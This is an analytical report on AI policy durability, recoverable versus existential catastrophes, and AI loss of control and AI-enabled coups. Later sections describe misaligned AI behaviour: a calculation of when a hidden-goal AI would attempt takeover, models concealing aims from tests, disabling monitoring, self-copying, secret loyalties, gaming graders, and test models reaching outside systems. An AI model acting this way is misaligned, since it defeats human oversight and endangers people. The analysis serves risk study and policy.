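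New federal AI rules are hard to pass even after a landslide. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. That would leave them four short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, 11 and 29 more than those totals. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour light regulation, while Hashim thinks Trump might now sign a strong bill. These voting thresholds protect existing policy, which at the federal level is mostly an absence of binding AI rules.

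The evidence suggests that timing matters at least as much as who benefits. Colorado's Act and the data centers that voters rejected were still plans, and were fairly easy to stop. But the critics are right that while the EU's duties are delayed another 16 months, companies can sell more hiring systems and employers can build their work around them. Postponing a data center gives the industry no comparable head start.

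### Why some commitments should be hard to break

People sometimes do better when they can't change their minds. Pierson gives the example of a king who lets parliament control taxation. His subjects then invest more because they no longer fear that he will seize their gains, and the king ends up richer too. Constitutional rights also need protection from temporary majorities, since the people who rely on them may be unpopular when they need them most. For example, a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision about one's benefits would give little protection if a government could suspend it whenever appeals became expensive.

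Companies likewise need to believe that a safety deadline will hold. Suppose a firm can spend €1 million preparing for a new duty, or do nothing and lose €3 million if the duty takes effect on time. If it doesn't, the preparation is wasted. The firm should prepare only if it thinks the deadline has more than a one-in-three chance of holding. After a few postponements it may stop preparing, and its unreadiness then becomes an argument for postponing again.

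Anthropic's pause pledge shows how hard it is for a company to bind itself. Semafor quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up and ignored his orders to release him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic had no such crew, because its board and managers could drop the pledge themselves. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outside observers now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

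That goes too far, because by Anthropic's account the policy did push it to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. But one company could adopt those safeguards alone. A promise to stop while rivals continue would need either an outside enforcer or a condition that the rivals stop too. Anthropic's difficulty with unclear tests is also a reason for legislators to be careful about what they lock into law. They could make it hard to abandon the requirement for evidence of safety while letting a regulator update the tests.

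### Expiry dates and reviews

When a law has an expiry date, political inaction ends it instead of keeping it in place. Suppose Congress has a 20% chance of acting on a subject during a two-year term. A law that stays until Congress repeals it has an 80% chance of lasting beyond the term, while a law that expires at the end of the term has a 20% chance. These odds are the same for good and bad laws, so an expiry date is useful mainly when keeping a bad law would do more harm than losing a good one.

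Prominent American examples show that renewal is common but not automatic.

| Law | Original expiry | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on assault weapons (1994) | 2004 | Let it lapse |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act (2001) | End of 2005 | Made 14 permanent; renewed two several times, then let them lapse in 2020 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | 2025 | Renewed it temporarily |
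| Personal income tax cuts (2017) | End of 2025 | Made most of them permanent |

Senators removed the AI override from the 2025 budget law, which made the tax cuts permanent. The June 2026 draft that proposed a three-year override would also have extended the cybersecurity law through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Even when a law survives its expiry date, the deadline can help improve it. In 2015, a deadline for the remaining Patriot Act powers helped reformers end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

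Four famous laws are too few to show how often such laws are renewed, but they suggest that laws with organised beneficiaries tend to survive, as the tax cuts did, and that a protective rule can disappear if its supporters can't win a new majority. The assault weapons ban expired more than twenty years ago, and its supporters have repeatedly failed to restore it.

Expiry dates suit overrides of state law and liability shields better than protections against irreversible harm. If an override lapses by mistake, states regain a power they can choose not to use. If a ban on releasing dangerous model weights lapses for a month, a developer can lawfully publish them, and renewing the ban won't undo the release. Such a ban needs a review clause, which requires officials to examine it by a certain date but leaves it in force until legislators change it.

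Review clauses have the opposite weakness, because a government can receive a critical report and ignore it. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses needed changing, but the Commission can't study how the high-risk duties work until they apply. In 1976, Colorado pioneered a system for its state agencies that combines expiry dates with reviews. Each agency expires on a set date unless legislators renew it after a published review, so they have to make a decision and have findings to base it on.

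A three-year override of state AI laws would have an end date, but Congress might have little evidence to review by then. States could not enforce the covered laws, so by the third year Congress would have no recent results from different states to compare. Companies would also have spent three years designing their products for a country without those laws. Congress could avoid some of this by letting a few states keep their rules during the override and paying for a study of the results.

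## Which global catastrophes humanity could recover from

A legislature can replace a bad AI law only if the legislature still exists. Some disasters would kill millions of people but leave the survivors with governments, farms and libraries they could use to rebuild. Others might kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to rebuild.

### Existential and endurable catastrophes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called global disasters from which humanity could eventually recover "endurable", such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Either disaster could be irreversible for the people and groups it destroyed, and Bostrom stressed that endurable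 does not mean acceptable.

The philosopher Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into three types: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. *Civilizational collapse*, a reference entry that cites Ord, describes collapse as a drastic and lasting fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world. A collapse is unrecoverable if people survive but never rebuild. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues in a terrible form that nobody can change, such as a permanent dictatorship.

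Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he expected most people to think the opposite.

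In a world of 8 billion people, a war that killed 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as bad as the difference between the two wars. But suppose the 80 million survivors of the first war recovered, and 100 million children were born each year for the next million years. Then 100 trillion people would live who would never have existed after the second war. Parfit noted that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years.

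Not everyone accepts that these future people should count so heavily. *Existential risks*, a short guide to the subject, cites Roberts (2015), who objects that we have a special responsibility to people already alive. Others accept Parfit's ranking but doubt its practical importance, because the risks are so unlikely and so poorly understood that the same effort might do more good elsewhere.

*Irrecoverable collapse* questions the factual assumption, which it traces to Parfit, that humanity would recover from losing 99% of its people. If recovery failed one time in ten, a war that caused such a loss would kill 7.92 billion people and also reduce humanity's expected future by a tenth. It would therefore threaten the long-term future as much as an extinction event one-tenth as likely.

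### Whether enough people would survive

To recover, humanity would need enough survivors, food, practical knowledge, energy and materials, and enough time before another disaster struck. Few people study recovery. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says that no university has a department for it, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country may no longer exist.

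Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of the world's food, water, power and government systems would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation.

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |
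| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Becomes more likely than not |

She is optimistic partly because she estimates that repopulating the Earth would take a minimum of only 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. Survivors would also live in many separate groups. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out would be only about 1 in 3,000.

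It matters a great deal whether the groups' chances of survival are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a shock that killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges this weakness. She thinks distance would protect most groups from one another's droughts, diseases and wars, but that survivors crowded into one habitable region would be much more vulnerable.

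Her estimates are also rough. She says some of her calculations use poor sources and dubious assumptions, and she spent three hours or less on most of the questions. The estimates are a useful starting point, but much too weak to support a decision that would put the whole population at risk.

### Food and the loss of sunlight

Rodriguez doubts that losing half the population, the mildest of these cases, would make civilisation collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects that the remaining supplies would last the 4 billion survivors only a few months to a year, and that violent competition would reduce them to between 10 and 100 million. The supplies might then last from one year to more than ten, long enough for people to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how to farm, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming today.

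A nuclear war could make ordinary farming impossible across much of the world by filling the upper atmosphere with soot from burning cities. Rodriguez cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. She expects the extreme cold to last one to ten years and farming to remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

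David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after such a disaster. It researches foods that need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Denkenberger and several other experts agreed with Rodriguez that the population would stay above the minimum even if the sky darkened severely.

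That is a much lower standard than feeding everyone. Sugar factories need power and spare parts, and fishing fleets need fuel, so these foods would help most where some industry and trade survived. Rodriguez worries that she may be assuming people would manage something just because it is technically possible.

### Rebuilding industry, and what kind of society would follow

Past recoveries are somewhat encouraging. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and Europe's population recovered in about two centuries, according to the video channel A Happier World's summary of a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hiroshima regained its population within ten years of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and according to the same summary, no collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's people.

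If 99% of people died today, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, and they would have books, tools and machines they could take apart and copy. MacAskill expects them to industrialise again, though it might take centuries. His main worry is energy, because solar panels and wind turbines would be hard to make at first. Survivors would probably start with coal, and people are using up the most accessible coal now. Leaving some of it in the ground would help survivors as well as the climate.

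The historical evidence that humanity could recover is weaker for industry than for farming. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began only once and then spread. Unlike the first inventors, survivors would know that industrialisation was possible, but they might not be able to grow enough food to spare workers for factories.

A second disaster could interrupt the recovery. According to an article published by Resilience, the Pueblo societies of North America went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Other archaeological evidence, however, suggests that populations which suffered frequent setbacks became better at recovering from them. Modern societies have little practice at recovering from such setbacks.

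A slow recovery is a smaller danger in itself. If natural disasters wipe out a species like ours about once in a million years, humanity would have roughly a 1% chance of dying out from one during a 10,000-year recovery. Wars, and weapons left over from before the collapse, could raise the risk of extinction considerably.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are unlikely, though he can't rule them out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A society could recover its population and industry but still lose much of what made its future worth protecting, for example if survivors rebuilt factories under warlords who had won the fight for food. Nobody has a good way to estimate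 the probability of this, and Rodriguez's figures leave it out.

### RAND's study of AI and extinction

In 2025, the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this by asking whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try.

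RAND researchers concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would have to intend to cause extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after society began to collapse. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control from humans would face few of these obstacles and would have unlimited time.

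The study covers only complete extinction, so it provides little evidence about unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. It found that releasing a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave survivors nowhere on Earth to live. These gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so stored food would run out before conditions improved.

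### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic leaves buildings, books and machines intact, so recovery depends mostly on how many people survive. Vermeer notes that a disease killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. His team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. To cause extinction, though, an AI would also have to infect or kill the communities that isolated themselves.

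Recovery could also fail if the disease persisted and small groups avoided one another for fear of infection until each became too small to survive. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a generation, because the benefits of living together would eventually outweigh the risk of infection.

How much AI helps someone start a pandemic is a separate question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in a real laboratory. Of 153 novices, 77 were randomly assigned access to leading AI models with safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

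Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on most other measures, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

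The organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

AI seems to help more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on such work, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. It also cites critics who think the difficulty of learning hands-on skills is overstated.

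Newer evidence is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The participants did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant.

Developers have become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not supply the expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but still fell short of the threshold for novel ones, "with some uncertainty". It reached the same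 conclusion about novel weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that Anthropic's judgement depends mostly on tests in which people look for weaknesses in the model's ideas and advice. These tests take a lot of expert time, so they may not keep pace with frequent releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records a change to the novel-weapons threshold, which makes judgements from before and after August harder to compare.

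Whether a weapon is known or novel affects humanity's chances of recovery. A known disease could cause a global catastrophe, but past plagues have always left many survivors. The near-total lethality in RAND's scenario would probably require new design work. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is therefore closer to the boundary between recoverable and existential disasters, though a model below it could still help someone kill millions.

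According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company puts strong biology safeguards on the version open to everyone and offers Mythos to approved organisations. These safeguards only work when they are switched on, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in them that lasted 11 months. Downloaded models may have no working safeguards.

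### Attacks on power and finance

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. An attacker with that ability might disable power or payment systems in many countries at once. Few people would die immediately, but water pumps, fuel stations, refrigerators and hospitals all need electricity.

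A financial failure would destroy records but leave grain stocks intact, and banks can rebuild accounts from backups. Food deliveries could still stop if nobody could pay for them. Power would be harder to restore if an attack damaged large grid transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

Recovery would fail only if engineers could not restart power in any major region before stored food ran out, and the survivors then failed at farming. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail worldwide, even after a disaster that killed half of all people. Manheim is more worried, and argues that one kind of complexity can make society fragile enough to create a catastrophic or even existential risk. Shared software fits this concern because one flaw can disable systems thousands of miles apart. Such a flaw would have much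 less effect on a farmer who grows her own food without electric pumps.

An attack on infrastructure alone therefore seems unlikely to end civilisation. It would be much more dangerous during a pandemic, when the technicians who could restore power might be sick, or after a war that had used up spare parts.

### Escalation to nuclear war

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without anyone intending it. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke identify six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could increase the chance of escalation. For example, an AI warning system might falsely detect a missile launch, and leaders who feared losing their own missiles would have only minutes to respond.

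*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* estimates that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. Vermeer's team nevertheless concluded that some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads were fired. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Rodriguez estimates from a simple scaling of older research that fallout from a war between the United States and Russia might make up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal.

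Food is the step most likely to fail, because survivors everywhere, including the Southern Hemisphere, would have to run out of stores before the climate recovered and find no other way to feed themselves. If they survived that period, they would face the shortage of easily reached coal and might still have nuclear weapons. Rodriguez considers it possible that people confined to one region, such as Australia, would make it uninhabitable by fighting over it.

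### Why no regulator may accept a recoverable catastrophe

Survivors of a recoverable catastrophe could learn from it, and might ban the technology that caused it, redesign their power grids or build up food stores. But regulators must not treat such a disaster as an acceptable experiment, because the victims could not agree to take part, nobody could end a pandemic at a planned time once it had spread, and no fund could compensate a billion families.

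A small chance of a recoverable catastrophe can still be unacceptable. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people would cause 100,000 deaths on average, even if humanity were certain to recover. A regulator who gave no weight to future generations would still have ample reason to refuse it. Parfit's comparison is a reason to make an extra effort to save the last 1% of people, but it doesn't make the deaths of the other 99% more tolerable.

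Preparing for recovery is still worthwhile, as long as nobody uses it to justify taking the risk. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would also help against disasters unrelated to AI, so they are worthwhile however dangerous AI turns out to be.

### Whether a smaller disaster would bring reform in time

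Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into acting before a larger one. Other disasters have led governments to act. They agreed the first international convention on safety at sea in 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank, and adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. But the World Health Organization's members took more than five years from the first cases of Covid-19 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the details of sharing pathogens and vaccines for later.

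Even if governments always respond to lesser AI disasters, a vastly larger one could strike before their reforms take effect. Suppose lesser disasters happen at random every 5 years on average, and the larger kind every 20. The chance that a lesser disaster comes first is 80%. If the reform it prompts takes 5 years to work, the larger disaster has a 22% chance of arriving in the meantime. Reform is therefore in place in time in only 62% of cases. If only half of the lesser disasters prompt reform, the figure falls to 52%.

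People also have to understand what the warning was about. The *Titanic*'s shortage of lifeboats was obvious, but after an outbreak, investigators might never learn whether an AI model had helped cause it, just as it is unclear how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Governments might respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by securing banks and do nothing about biological risks. They might even race to build the same capability for their own armed forces.

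Test results can give warning without a disaster. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, and announced this a day later. The warning led OpenAI to strengthen the protections on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level, but the company still released it. This is one company's response to a risk it had described in advance, so it is weak evidence of how governments would react to a surprise.

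Governments can also rehearse for disasters. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises built around an AI-assisted outbreak. Proposed capabilities include closer monitoring of who is acquiring dangerous technology and better systems for detecting disease early. An exercise creates less public pressure than a real disaster, but a government can hold one this year and find out which of its laboratories would be too slow to identify a new virus.

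## Whether loss of control or permanent AI-backed rule could be reversed

Survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear winter could rebuild without anyone working to stop them. Recovery would be much harder if an AI system had escaped human control and could resist shutdown, or if a small group ruled with the help of AI and used it against anyone who tried to remove them. People could also lose control slowly, by handing over one role after another until they lacked the power to take any back.

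### Yudkowsky and Soares's one-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider losing control the default outcome of building one.

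*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the After period, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the Before period, since a failed test in the After period would leave nobody to learn from it. The methods therefore have to work in the After period without having been tested there.

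The difference between those conditions matters to an AI that can reason about its own situation. The book's online supplement gives the example of making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to test whether he could be trusted as dictator of the country. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still deny him the real job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do if he commanded an army.

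A short calculation shows when tests would mislead. Suppose an AI has aims that conflict with human interests. Compared with not trying, it gains G if a takeover succeeds and loses L if the takeover fails. If p is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile for the AI only when

p > L/(G + L)

If an AI would lose nine times as much from a failed attempt to take control as it would gain from a successful one, it waits until its chance of success exceeds 90%, and every earlier test finds nothing wrong. If the gain is nine times the loss, it tries as soon as its chance exceeds 10%, and most such attempts would fail, which would warn people. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little to lose by trying early, so even an AI that plans ahead could give people a warning.

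In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky adds that the means of correcting errors can itself fail. In 1982, NASA engineers radioed new battery software to the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so it could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. An AI that can disable its monitoring or block an update would put its developers in a similar position.

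Yudkowsky's other space example is the Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that leaked vapours collected in its fuel lines over 11 months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not exactly reproduce those 11 months. Yudkowsky thinks researchers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space, and that the step from a weak AI to a superintelligence is much bigger than the step from a test chamber to space.

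### Whether earlier failures would give enough warning

Many critics reply that AI improves in steps, so smaller failures will come first. An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* expects a long series of AI systems, each more capable than the last and trusted with more. An early one does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and one may eventually run a town. For a takeover to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds this highly unlikely, and so thinks humanity would fail only after missing many chances to prevent it.

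Suppose there are 20 generations of AI before one could take over, and each has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden aim. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 12% chance that none exposes it. But later generations may be better at concealment, and a flaw in the tests could leave the same aim undetected in all 20.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, agrees in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that some failures would allow no second attempt. He points out that researchers can still learn from lesser failures, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. People also sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time, as with the moon landing, after practising in safer but similar enough conditions. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry is that such practice may not be possible with AI.

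Yudkowsky replies that a failure that happens in steps can still be too fast to correct. France spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts meant to stop a German invasion. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest instead, faster than French commanders had calculated. It crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions.

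A critic in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* thinks there is a fairly strong argument that gradual progress will keep people safe, and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't address it adequately. The post argues that a weaker AI which tries to take over and fails might teach people something useful, but that a misaligned superintelligence would succeed. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, accepts that experiments on weaker AIs are informative, and most of his critics accept that nobody can safely test the final step to superintelligence, but they disagree about how much the lessons from weaker AIs would apply to it.

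Analogies can't settle this. One of Yudkowsky's critics observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, but the story of the Mars probe is also true. A better test would be to apply the safety methods developed for one generation of AI, unchanged, to the next few generations. The one-try argument would become much stronger if the methods often failed. It would be encouraging if they kept working, though the last step would still be untested. Researchers would also have to check that a falling failure rate reflected better behaviour and not just better performance on the tests.

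Even if there is only one try, it could succeed. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to the claim that building a superintelligence with something like today's techniques would kill everyone, but doubts that this justifies the book's unqualified title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare considers it unproven how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Much could change before then, including the techniques.

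Other AI systems might also help to stop one that escaped. Yudkowsky objects that several superintelligences that nobody knew how to align could bargain and share the gains, leaving humanity out. His objection is convincing if none of them is trustworthy. But people could also use weaker systems that they have better reason to trust, and armies, courts and power companies can act against an AI that does not yet have a decisive advantage. These defences are weakest when all the AI systems share a fault, which might happen if their developers trained them in similar ways.

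### The evidence in 2026

During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI models under internal test reached outside systems. The companies involved detected and contained the incident, but Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs. The incident fits the critics' expectation that partial failures come first. It also suggests that a company can misjudge a warning even when it employs people to watch for one.

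In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough, so this reassurance lasts only until the models improve. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

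The following month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of being helpful, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano has argued against Yudkowsky that researchers can learn a lot about alignment by trial and error, so his warning does not come from a general distrust of experiments. It is one expert's forecast, and there are no past AI takeovers to check it against.

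METR's judgement is compatible with Christiano's warning, because a model that cannot take over in July 2026 may have a successor that can by 2029. METR's review gives little reason to expect that current safeguards would stop that successor.

### Stopping an AI that has spread

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building kill switches, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A kill switch is most likely to work while the AI runs only on its developer's computers. If the AI has copied itself to machines in many countries, no single company or government can shut down every copy.

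*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three extreme measures the United States could take alone and at short notice if a rogue AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics an AI depends on. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse might take about 150 detonations. Many computers would probably survive, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. The damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake the operation for an attack on them.

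Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread or for its copies to coordinate. But the network has many routes and no central switch, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to work. Shutting it down would also cut off services that people need to survive and to organise a response. Any copies already running on their own machines could keep running without a connection.

Governments could instead release specialised AI programs to find and disable the rogue AI. This would cause less collateral damage, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

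Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a situation is therefore paramount. He calls the analysis preliminary and considers only the worst case. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data center, which would do far less harm and probably work better early on.

A fast response could therefore matter more than a powerful one. If an AI were running at 10 sites and the number doubled every day, officials would have to deal with 20 sites if they took a day to respond and 1,280 if they took a week. Real spread would be less regular, since an AI needs suitable computers and their owners might notice the intrusion, but officials would still lose a great deal by arguing about who was in charge.

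Planning could save some of that time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. In a RAND exercise that Shenk and colleagues describe, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it. A government that blamed another country for an AI's attack could start a war and lose the help it needed to stop the AI.

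Loss of control becomes irreversible once an AI can keep running on equipment that people can't find or switch off, and can replace whatever they destroy. Signs of danger well before that point would include a model trying to copy itself without permission, tamper with its monitoring or behave differently when it detects a test. The best reason to doubt that an AI will get that far is that it currently depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The largest models also run only on expensive hardware that is hard to hide. These protections will weaken as smaller models become more capable and robots do more of the maintenance.

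### How dictatorships have ended

A group of people who kept control of advanced AI could also use it to make their rule permanent. No dictatorship has yet lasted forever, because rulers die, need others to carry out their orders, and face rivals abroad.

| What ended past regimes | Example | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Spain held free elections in 1977, two years after Franco died | AI systems could keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions |
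| Defection | Romania's army turned against Ceaușescu in 1989 | Automated forces and offices would need fewer people who could refuse |
| Outside pressure | Allied armies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | A regime with far better AI could defeat its rivals, or rule everywhere |

Defection by insiders has been the most common danger for dictators. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that insider coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A dictator's death in office has rarely ended the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases they examined.

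An obedient army would change more than an immortal ruler would, because regimes can usually find another leader but have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. They describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize power.

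A head of government could order the military to adopt AI systems that obey the leader personally. These systems would carry out illegal orders that human soldiers sometimes refuse. Someone at an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally until it had spread through the government and the armed forces, and it might pass the loyalty on to later models that it helped to train. Or a few company executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into their opponents' computers.

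All three reduce the number of people who have to take part. Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 0.6% chance of staying secret. With five people, the chance is 77%. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of humans a government needs matters.

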